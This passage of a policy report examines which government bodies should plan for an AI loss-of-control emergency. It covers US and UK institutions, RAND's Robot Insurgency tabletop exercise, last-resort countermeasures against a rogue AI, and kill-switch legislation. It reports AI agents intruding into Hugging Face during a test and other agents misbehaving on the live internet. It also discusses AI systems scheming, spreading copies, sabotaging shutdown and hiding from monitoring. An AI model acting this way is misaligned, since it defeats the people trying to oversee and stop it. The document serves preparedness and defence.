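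The task force also has two aims that may conflict. In the announcement that Townhall reproduces, Trump puts America's lead in AI before the protection of Americans' interests. Officials ordered to keep the country ahead have a reason to doubt a warning that would stop a leading company's work for a month. The Pentagon has the same conflict.

Supporters of the centre could reply that every government has to weigh speed against safety, and that an elected leader should do this rather than a department with its own interest in the result. That reply would be fair if the leader heard both sides. The leader would be more likely to hear both if the official who warned of the danger were not also responsible for keeping America ahead in AI.

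### A task force without a statute

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, the Hindustan Times reported. Representative Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public relations exercise.

Trahan's point matters for planning because a president can dissolve a task force as easily as he created it. Trump has already rescinded President Biden's AI order, and Clayton is the second "AI czar" of Trump's second term, after the venture capitalist David Sacks, who remains an outside participant. A law could give a central planning office a budget, permanent staff and a duty to report to Congress.

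A law would not guarantee a plan, though. Congress required a catastrophe annex in 2022, and it is still unclear whether it exists. A task force with the president's support might produce a usable plan sooner than a department with a legal duty and no deadline.

This task force may have little of that support for work on loss of control. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised concerns including loss of control, Trump blamed "negative forces" for bringing them up. A leader who thinks the danger is invented is unlikely to take part in an exercise on how to respond to it.

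Trump has done more about AI than these remarks suggest. In the week before he announced the task force, he signed an accord in which companies promised to work to prevent their AI tools from hacking other systems. His officials have since demanded incident reports and commissioned the study that covers control of models. They could probably draft much of a contingency plan without his close attention, but he would have to decide himself how much damage from a shutdown he was willing to accept.

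### The British system of lead departments

Under Britain's "lead government department" model, the department that deals with a subject every day normally plans for emergencies in it, rather than the prime minister's office. Other departments support the lead department. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains that this puts the people with the most relevant knowledge, contacts and powers in charge.

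The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, runs the overall system. Its COBR Directorate, named after the briefing rooms where ministers meet during a crisis, monitors dangers, develops contingency plans for those it considers priorities, and coordinates the lead departments. The government formed the directorate in 2025 by merging the long-term resilience team with the one that managed emergencies. A committee of ministers, the National Security Council (Resilience), has overseen the longer-term work since July 2024, according to the UK Government.

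The government puts the most serious risks in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. A lead department is responsible for each risk and estimates how likely it is to occur in the next two to five years and how much harm it would do. Outside experts review the estimate. The department also helps write a reasonable worst-case scenario for the risk, and officials check whether the country could meet the demands of these scenarios. Their 2026 review covered 23 kinds of response capability.

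This procedure would be useful in planning for a hostile AI because one department would have to write down what it was preparing for. Responsibility for an event that disabled power and communications across the country might also pass quickly to the centre of government, since the Cabinet Office has strengthened its leading role in "whole-system" emergencies.

### Where loss of control appears

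In February 2026, an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his written answer of 25 February, *Artificial Intelligence*, Dan Jarvis (2026) did not promise to add them. He said the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's separate AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios.

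The Cabinet Office uses "chronic" for dangers that gradually undermine the economy, security or people's way of life. The term fits a slow, accidental loss of control fairly well, but not an AI system that escapes and reaches a power company within three days. Emergency planners need a specific event to rehearse, including what happens in the first hour and what stops working.

The science department's scenarios might have provided this, but Jarvis did not say whether anyone had used them to write a plan. The classified assessment may also contain a scenario that the public register leaves out.

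Another question, submitted on the same day, asked the science department how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan (2026), in an answer also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, described research but named no coordinating mechanism. He mentioned the AI Security Institute's work on models' ability to evade control, and a fund that would distribute up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow people's goals.

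His department did have a team for this, the Central AI Risk Function. According to the House of Lords Library, the department set it up in autumn 2023 to work with the institute and coordinate efforts to reduce AI risks, including loss of control. The minister may have given an incomplete answer. Still, an MP reading both replies would have learned about a register and some research, but not whom to contact in an emergency.

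Shortly before, on 3 February, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had published a paper on the same subject, *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*. The Longterm Wiki lists government coordination on AI risks and incidents as one of the centre's areas of work. In a September 2025 report, the centre had warned that Britain's safeguards relied heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies.

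The Cabinet Office updated the National Risk Register in July. The changes it highlighted include failures of digital systems, national disruption to data infrastructure, and cyberattacks on critical services. A hostile AI could cause any of these, so the register gives departments a basis for managing the consequences. Finding and removing an AI system that caused a blackout would be a separate task. When the Cabinet Office discusses AI itself, under longer-term challenges, it mentions jobs, social trust and fake videos.

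Britain's Home Defence Programme is closer to the plan that supporters of the centre want. It combines military and civil planning, updates the "War Books" that the government keeps for wartime, and will include a national exercise. But the programme is for international hostilities affecting the UK, so officials might not know whether they could use it if an AI attacked without any state behind it. The exercise would be a good opportunity to find out.

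### AI moves to the Cabinet Office

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department. He moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office (UK Government, *Machinery of Government changes*). He also created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet under Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant (Markson, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, 2026). Narayan became Britain's first cabinet-level AI minister (Akin Gump, *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister*, 2026).

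The institute understands advanced models but cannot give orders to other departments, a problem the move could solve. Its testers now work in the same part of government as the officials who manage national crises, so their warnings should reach those officials more directly. The arrangement is also awkward, because the institute's own agents misbehaved on the live internet that July. If that happened again, the centre would be responsible both for the test and for coordinating any response.

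Burnham's new AI Taskforce does not obviously have the job of planning for hostile or uncontrolled AI systems. The UK Government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gives the taskforce's remit as improving public services and increasing growth and prosperity. Its chair, Lord Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic, reports directly to the prime minister, while the taskforce reports to Romeo and Narayan. Narayan said that having AI at the cabinet table would help to "secure our country", but the announcement does not make anyone responsible for planning for loss of control.

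The government compares the new taskforce with the one that obtained Covid-19 vaccines, a small unit that answered clearly to the prime minister. The vaccine taskforce is a good example of what the centre can do when it gives a goal high priority. But ministers could measure its progress by counting doses, and almost everyone wanted the vaccines. An AI emergency plan would have no visible results in a normal year, and it might require the new taskforce to prepare to switch off services it had just persuaded departments to adopt.

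It is also unclear who inherited the older planning work. The fact sheet on the changes lists AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the institute among the responsibilities going to the Cabinet Office, but does not mention the AI risk register or the Central AI Risk Function.

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop calls the break-up of the science department a mistake. She points out that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and create uncertainty for staff. The department had only recently recovered from the disruption of being set up in 2023. She also doubts that centralising AI policy will help the public sector adopt AI, since the government's digital service struggled to make similar changes from the Cabinet Office. Her criticism is mainly about ordinary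 policy, but confusion over responsibilities would be more dangerous in an emergency.

### Attention and turnover

Central offices deal with whatever is most urgent, and a plan for an event that has never happened can usually wait. In the year to July 2026, COBR supported responses to heatwaves, storms, two attacks, war in the Middle East, a meningitis outbreak and a virus on a ship. This work gives its staff more practice at managing crises than almost anyone else in government, but it may also leave them little time to work out how to remove an AI from a cloud company's servers.

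The American task force has a similar problem because its leaders have other jobs. Clayton still runs the intelligence community, and his vice chairs manage a regulator, a Pentagon research office and the federal personnel system. Their deputies would probably do most of the work, but deputies cannot settle a dispute between cabinet members. A central unit would need at least a few people with no other job, and they would have to rely on an AI institute or a developer for nearly all their technical knowledge.

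Elections and changes of leader cause further delays. When Burnham took office, he replaced all eight Cabinet Office ministers, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation*. Some experience remained, because Jarvis returned to the Cabinet Office and Narayan kept responsibility for AI. British civil servants also stay when ministers leave, and more than 4,500 of them have taken the Cabinet Office's crisis management course since 2023. American presidents replace many more of their senior officials, so a plan that existed only in the White House would be more likely to be lost when the staff who wrote it left.

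The most serious objection is that a coordinating office can hold meetings for years while each department assumes another is writing the plan. Supporters of the centre can answer that the prime minister or president should assign the plan to a lead agency, set a deadline and ask to see the result. The centre would then settle disputes and make the largest decisions, while the lead agency kept the plan up to date.

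That answer is harder to apply in Britain now that the Cabinet Office holds AI policy and oversees other departments' preparations. If it also became the lead department for loss of control, another body would have to check its work. The government is setting up independent panels to examine its plans for whole-system crises, and ran a pilot in December 2025. Those panels could also review an AI plan if they included people who understood the models and had clearance to read the secret parts.

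A government can quickly put a department in charge of a risk. In December 2025, the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Parliament in a short written statement that the science department would take over policy and response for severe space weather, the solar storms that can damage satellites and power grids (Starmer, 2025). Seven months later his successor broke up that department, and the government had to reassign responsibility for space weather.

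## Who would have the means to stop the system

The disagreement over who should lead is partly about who could stop a hostile AI. Supporters of defence ministries point to the ministries' cyber units and weapons, supporters of civil agencies to the agencies' contacts in power and water companies, and supporters of AI institutes to the institutes' knowledge of the models. A body that could stop a hostile AI by itself would have a very strong claim to write the plan. However, evidence from role-plays, desk studies and the events of summer 2026 suggests that the people best placed to stop a system early do not work for a government.

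### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, starting in spring 2025. Players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). A facilitator played the national security adviser. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

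In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

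Fifty people played, with 11 to 14 in each session. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of whom had served as principals. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The fourth session consisted entirely of current and former officials, while the third had one among 12 players. RAND invited people from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. That list does not include the Department of Homeland Security, which would have to do much of the relief work.

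Players in every session spent much of the first turn discussing who was behind the attack, particularly whether it was China. The scenario did not reveal the answer, but their advice to the president depended on it. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would deter or forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they thought the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks, which would be hard to do while mobilising against China.

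The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening cyber defences for essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, although isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital that depends on it, and the players themselves worried about the side effects of emergency measures.

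Once they knew that an AI was responsible, all four groups wanted to attack it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. In every session, some players also argued that AI research should continue while the country was under attack, because the country would need AI of its own to defend itself. Isolating data centres could hinder that research, since researchers would need many of the same machines.

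The players turned to companies more than to government agencies. They thought only the firms that make and operate robots and control systems could help shut them down selectively, and some of those firms are abroad. They looked to AI developers to help them understand the rogue agents, because most of the talent is in the private sector. They also expected the government to depend on network owners for information about what the AI was doing. To decide which infrastructure to protect first, they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, but found that it did not specify what to unplug. Smith and colleagues do not report that any group chose a lead agency.

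Much of what the players wanted did not exist, as far as they knew. They wanted ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephones and networks they needed to coordinate. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public and could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the response.

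Smith and colleagues draw three priorities from these discussions: the ability to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. They also intend to run the scenario again with better-developed options. Some players might be able to trace the attack quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure, so that the researchers can see which improvement helps most. Others might be given a finished playbook to criticise.

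### What these role-plays can show

A role-play of this size can reveal which questions officials will ask and which answers nobody has ready, but it cannot show whether a measure would work. Many players thought it might be almost impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI, but the designers had already decided that the AI had spread around the world. They also decided that the government would know the culprit after a week, while a real investigation could take longer or reach the wrong conclusion.

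Some findings deserve more weight than others. The importance of tracing the attack, the need for selective shutdowns and the wish to cooperate with China came up in all four sessions, with very different groups of players. The warning about compromised communications came up in only one session, but it follows so directly from the scenario that it needs little further support. Even agreement across all four sessions is limited evidence, because one team wrote the scenario, chose the players and interpreted the notes. The team also made small changes to the scenario between sessions. Smith and colleagues present the results as an initial view and say they would need many more runs to judge which policies are best.

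RAND Europe later used the same method with more officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated crisis involving AI. This makes the exercises a better guide to how European governments might think. But the players still only give orders, and nobody has to find and disconnect the right server.

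### Telling an enemy from an accident in time

Officials would have to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. Knowing whose system it was would tell them whom to call and whether to suspect a foreign state. They would also need to know whether the system was working against them, because that determines whether simply disconnecting it is likely to be enough to stop it.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, answering the first question took days, even though the victim had good logs and the developer was in the same country and had strong legal reasons to cooperate. The search could take much longer if an AI erased its traces or a foreign developer denied involvement.

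OpenAI did not answer the second question until later in the summer, which is probably normal. A presentation of In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system has gone wrong. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, recommends that before anyone deploys an AI system, it should have a short-term containment plan that sets out what to do with the system while investigators look for the cause.

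Such a plan can be carried out before anyone knows why a system misbehaved. A developer could suspend a suspicious agent's passwords and keep its logs whether the agent was scheming or had misread an instruction. Officials would still need to know the cause before accusing another country. If the system's developer was cooperating, they could reasonably expect to learn the cause within days, but they should not count on learning it within hours.

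The US government has begun to write guidance on this. NIST and CAISI plan to start with cyberattacks against AI systems and, separately, incidents in which people misuse AI or it malfunctions. The guidance on misuse and malfunction will focus on harm to national security and public safety, so it would be the natural place to cover a hostile AI. But a malfunctioning AI and one that an intruder has taken over may look the same at first, so the division could cause trouble if two teams had to decide whose guidance applied.

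### The measures of last resort

People who favour a military lead sometimes assume that the armed forces could stop a rogue AI if everything else failed. The RAND scientist Michael Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three of these options. It considers only the most extreme case, in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens the survival of the US government or the well-being of humanity. Vermeer chose measures that might work globally and that the United States might conceivably take alone and at short notice.

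The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The resulting electromagnetic pulse could damage the electronics and power lines that the AI needs. The president and the nuclear forces control these weapons, and few other countries have anything similar. But Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option. He doubts that a pulse would reliably disable the computers that matter, because buildings and modern equipment offer some protection and nobody could measure the effect without trying it. A global attack would require many weapons. It would also damage the power and communications that people needed to keep fighting the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

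Shutting down the internet would, in theory, stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. The means to do this are divided among private network companies, the organisations that maintain the internet's address system, and the owners of cables and exchanges in many countries. Many are outside the United States, so an order from an American president would not be enough. The internet's designers also built it to keep working when parts fail, and a capable AI might find routes that ordinary users could not. Even a successful shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI in place. People would then have to coordinate the removal of those copies without the internet, while dealing with the failure of payments, traffic systems and much else.

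The remaining option is to fight the AI with specialised AI tools. Some would spread through computer networks and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, while others would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more promising than the other options, partly because their owners could devote whole data centres to them. But they are speculative, and a tool with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape control. No agency can count on having such a tool, and building one would probably require a leading developer's models and computers as well as the skills of a military or intelligence cyber unit.

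Vermeer's study weakens the case for defence ministries where it might have seemed strongest, because only one of the three options is purely military and he considers it highly unattractive. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or dividing a network, and says these would often be better when responders know where the system is. His results therefore apply to the worst case, after local containment has failed, and should not discourage planners from preparing for smaller incidents. He suggests that if governments and companies had already planned together, they could rely on quick local, regional and national action instead of a single global measure.

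### Where planning should start

*The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started*, a 2025 RAND paper by Boudreaux, Vermeer and two colleagues, suggests how governments should begin. According to Gruetzemacher, it argues that the planning is urgent, and its outline concentrates on the institutions and governance that a response would need. Starting there makes sense because the players in the Robot Insurgency exercise struggled first with what to decide and whom to ask. An agency could agree on its contacts and decision makers long before anyone had built a tool for hunting rogue AI.

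Somani and colleagues add that preparation for an incident should include protecting model weights and the techniques behind them from theft. This would also preserve a means of response, because a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own machines but not a copy that a thief runs elsewhere.

These studies are not fully independent of one another. Boudreaux and Vermeer worked on both the exercise and the outline, and Gruetzemacher, whose framework draws on Vermeer's research, reviewed Vermeer's study of last resorts. Their shared view that governments need plans in advance is plausible, but it comes from a small group of specialists, most of them at RAND.

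### Who could carry out each task today

The table shows who could now carry out each part of a response in the United States. It covers only practical ability, because a company may be able to disconnect a machine even if no official has the legal power to make it do so.

| Task | Who has the means now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect strange behaviour | Developers, through tests and monitoring; security staff at the victim | Independent checks and a reliable route to the government |
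| Identify the system | The developer and the owners of affected networks, with help from the FBI, intelligence agencies and CAISI | One team with access to everyone's logs |
| Stop a model on its developer's machines | The developer | Somebody outside the company who can challenge a decision to continue |
| Stop a copy on rented machines | The cloud company | A quick way to find the copy and the other customers who would lose service |
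| Stop a copy on private machines | Each owner | A way to find and reach the owners |
| Disable robots, drones and vehicles | Their makers and operators, some of them abroad | Selective off switches that the AI cannot override |
| Disconnect a region's network or power | Network and power companies | A tested order of shutdown and working backups |
| Act on servers abroad | Foreign companies and governments; US military and intelligence cyber units | Agreements with other governments, particularly China |
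| Remove every copy | Owners of the machines, with security firms and the developer | A full inventory, and proof that no copy remains |
| Keep people alive and restore services | Utilities, hospitals, states and towns, with FEMA's support | Plans for failures in many regions at once |

Private companies appear in nearly every row and have the most control at the beginning, for example over detection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception. Developers are best placed to see such behaviour, through a model's tests and internal records, while an official watching a power grid would see only the effects of that behaviour.

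Gruetzemacher argues that without significant new regulation, only developers are likely to stop a truly adversarial AI while the incident is still Class 0, the mildest class in his scheme. He wants each developer to prepare its own response framework, with rules for reporting worrying behaviour and internal circuit-breakers that would contain a system early.

The July intrusion supports his view of who had the means to stop the system, but it also shows why having the means is not enough, since OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after the June alert. In both that intrusion and the British institute's smaller incident, the operator stopped its own agents without needing help from an army, emergency agency or minister.

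As an AI system spreads, the ability to stop it passes from its developer to other people. Vox notes that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so even an ordinary shutdown involves more than one machine. If an AI copied itself onto rented computers, the developer might be unable to reach it, and the cloud company would be best placed to help. If an open-weight model were running on a company's own machines, that company might be the only one able to stop it. Once copies existed in several countries, no single organisation could stop them all.

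### What this does to each placement

In the early stages, a lead agency needs to reach the right engineer quickly and persuade or compel that person to act, so it does not seem to need its own means of attack. This strengthens the case for the AI institutes, since their lack of troops and equipment matters much less when a developer can stop the system. But the institutes mostly know the people who prepare models for testing. In an emergency they would need to reach the engineers on night duty and somebody at the company with the authority to interrupt a valuable service.

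The players wanted backups and selective shutdowns, which favors civil agencies because both measures depend on companies that CISA and FEMA already deal with. Many of the steps worth taking before anyone has identified the attacker are also civil ones. The agencies would have to extend their contacts to AI developers and the large cloud companies, and CISA would need to regain some of the staff it has lost.

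Defence ministries can operate abroad and have separate communications, and they are already responsible for early containment on their own classified systems. Elsewhere, their capabilities would matter mainly after developers and cloud companies had failed to stop the system. This is a good reason to include military planners from the start, but a poor one for letting them write the whole plan.

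The centre of government has few technical means of stopping an AI system. Its advantage is that it can choose between incompatible responses, as the Robot Insurgency players had to when deciding whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner. A president's committee would probably meet too late to influence the first containment measures, but it could improve them by telling companies in advance that the government would support an early shutdown, even if the alarm proved false.

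Developers have the means to stop their models and would have to write part of the plan, but having them lead it has drawbacks. A developer loses money and time when it stops a model, so its staff may be too ready to decide that stopping is unnecessary. It also has no authority over a rival's model or a city's power supply. A government agency could lead instead, leaving the developer to stop its own model but agreeing with it beforehand on the signs that require it to do so.

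### Exercises that would test the means

Better exercises could settle much of this disagreement. Ordering a data centre's isolation is easier than carrying it out, so the next exercises should include the people who would have to do it. A developer's night staff could receive an ambiguous alert without warning, while observers record how long the staff took to identify the model, suspend its access and call the government. A cloud company would then have to find copies of the model on a test network and say which customers would lose service if it disconnected those copies. Power and hospital staff would check whether their backups would last until the clean-up was finished.

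The organisers should vary the cause and keep it from the players. In some runs the system would be working against its operators, in others it would have malfunctioned, and in others a foreign state would be using it. Players would record their best guess at the cause after six hours, a day and three days. If they were usually wrong after a day, governments would have good reason to rely on measures that don't depend on knowing the cause and to delay accusing other countries. The results would also show whether people do better when they can say "we don't know yet" than when they have to name a culprit.

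Companies and officials would have to agree on when an alert becomes an emergency. For ordinary cyberattacks, *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) recommends that government and industry decide together in advance what information they need and how they will judge whether an incident is serious enough to activate a joint plan. An exercise could test such a rule by including false alarms, since companies and officials would soon abandon a rule that shut down a cloud region every month.

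The organisers could compare lead agencies by running the same scenario with each one in charge and measuring how quickly it got the developer and the cloud company to act. The case for a defence ministry would be stronger if most runs ended with copies of the system on foreign servers that only its cyber units could reach. If developers and cloud companies contained most of the systems within hours, the lead could go to whichever civil body they answered fastest. The worst result would be that the companies could not find or stop their own systems in time, because no lead agency could make up for that.

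## Who has the legal power to shut down computers, cut networks or use force

Developers and cloud companies can switch off their own machines without government permission. Legal powers matter when a company refuses, when it disagrees with officials about the danger, or when the machines belong to someone who has done nothing wrong. A government body that planned to shut down computers, cut networks or use force, but had no power to order it, would have to persuade another body to give the order, possibly at night and on poor evidence.

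Trade and product rules mostly govern withdrawing a model, and telecommunications law covers cutting networks. Domestic law governs the use of troops at home, and the UN Charter governs their use abroad. Legislators wrote most of these rules before anyone expected an AI system to be the attacker.

### The export order of June 2026

The US government has already used an export law to force a company to withdraw AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

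The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but it considered the software flaws found this way minor and said other public models could find them too. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the same discovery made a cyberweapon usable and that the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

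Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. This letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

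The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. A more basic problem is that a customer who uses a model over the internet may not be receiving an export, because they send a question and get an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and had said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

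The Commerce Department could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the original code from it. According to the essay, there is no good reason to treat distillation differently. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds, and the government later lifted the ban.

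Even if it were clearly legal, an export ban would be a poor tool against a hostile AI, because it controls who receives a technology and not what the technology does. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in the company's own test, so a ban on foreign customers would not have stopped them. Rozenshtein warns that controls on model weights might also bar foreign researchers from working on the problems that worried the government.

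### Other American powers over companies

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The threat must come largely from abroad. The act might therefore apply to a stolen American model running on a foreign company's computers, but not to an American developer's own experiment. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the act is an even weaker basis than export law for the June order, partly because Congress barred presidents from using it to control "informational materials". That phrase could arguably cover a model and its answers.

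The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other work when national defence needs it. The government can also use it to collect information from industry, as President Biden did in his rules on reporting AI safety tests. In an emergency, the government might use it to get computing power or engineers' time quickly. Using it to make a company stop selling or running a product would require a very broad reading of the law. Its main powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

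Current American law therefore gives the Commerce Department the most tested way to withdraw a model. This slightly favours an AI institute as planner, since CAISI is in the same department and could supply the technical evidence for an order. But a different Commerce office issues the letters, and CAISI depends on the companies' goodwill.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would give the power to homeland security officials instead. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, restrict or shut off their models. The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, could order them to use it after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

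According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary would first have to find that an incident had occurred. Incidents would include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. They would also include unintended conduct by an AI that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell a company to reduce the system's computing power or switch off one of its abilities.

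The company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and could later go to a federal appeals court, but the restrictions would stay in place while the secretary reconsidered. Defying an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

This would be a much better basis for a contingency plan than export law. It specifies who decides, on what grounds and in what order to take the measures, which resembles Gruetzemacher's escalation ladder. It would also settle much of the argument about which body should do the planning, since CISA would need a plan for using its new power.

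The bill has large gaps. It covers only developers that offer their model to customers and earn at least $500 million a year from it, which excludes smaller laboratories. An order to the developer also wouldn't stop a stolen copy running on someone else's machines. The emergency powers generally apply to behaviour outside controlled tests, so Anadolu Agency doubts that the July intrusion, which prompted the bill, would have triggered them. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days.

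Congress could close most of these gaps by covering cloud companies, shortening the deadline and including tests that affect outsiders, but CISA's loss of staff is harder to fix through legislation.

### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

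The Commission's AI Office does the technical work, so in Europe the testers and the regulator already belong to one organisation. This is some evidence that an AI institute could hold legal powers, but the arrangement is too new to show whether it will make developers less open with the office.

The Commission's powers resemble those of a product safety authority, which can take a dangerous product off the market but does not remove it from people's homes. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop it from running in an American data centre, and would have little effect on copies that no longer had a seller. The Commission may also hold discussions with the developer before it orders anything, which is fair to the developer but slow when a system is spreading. If a hostile AI were loose in Europe, officials would probably depend on national police, security agencies and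 network regulators for the first few hours.

### The gap in British powers

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. It proposed a preparedness framework modelled on the country's approach to biological threats. According to Nathan Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the centre wanted the government's planned AI bill to include emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

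The centre's claim needs one qualification. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes the loss of energy, water or communications. They could probably use such regulations to close a data centre. But the emergency must have begun or be about to begin, and existing law must be inadequate. The regulations also lapse after a week unless Parliament approves them. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2026 the Cabinet Office asked for views on a coming review of the act. The review would be an obvious occasion to decide whether ministers could use the act against a hostile AI before it does any damage.

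The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before Parliament in 2026, would make larger data centres regulated essential services, as a minister explained in a July debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. They would have to manage their risks and report incidents to Ofcom, the communications regulator, under government amendments recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). The bill as introduced would also let ministers direct regulated organisations to take specific steps when a cyber threat endangers national security. A court might accept an order to isolate a data centre as one of those steps, but planners would be relying on a power that was not written for shutdowns.

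The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a more explicit power, with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations that let a secretary of state shut down a data centre or an AI system running in it. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had helped compromise important networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life.

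The amendment requires more practical preparation than the American bill. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the government open, and take part in regular emergency exercises. Before restarting after a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The secretary of state would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If officials enforced the order themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to change or cancel their requirements or to award compensation.

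One definition might be too narrow, because it covers only AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It might not cover a model that escaped from a laboratory before its release, and developers and governments understand unreleased models least.

The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early June. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a similar power as a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports that another peer, Lord Tarassenko, wanted to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers.

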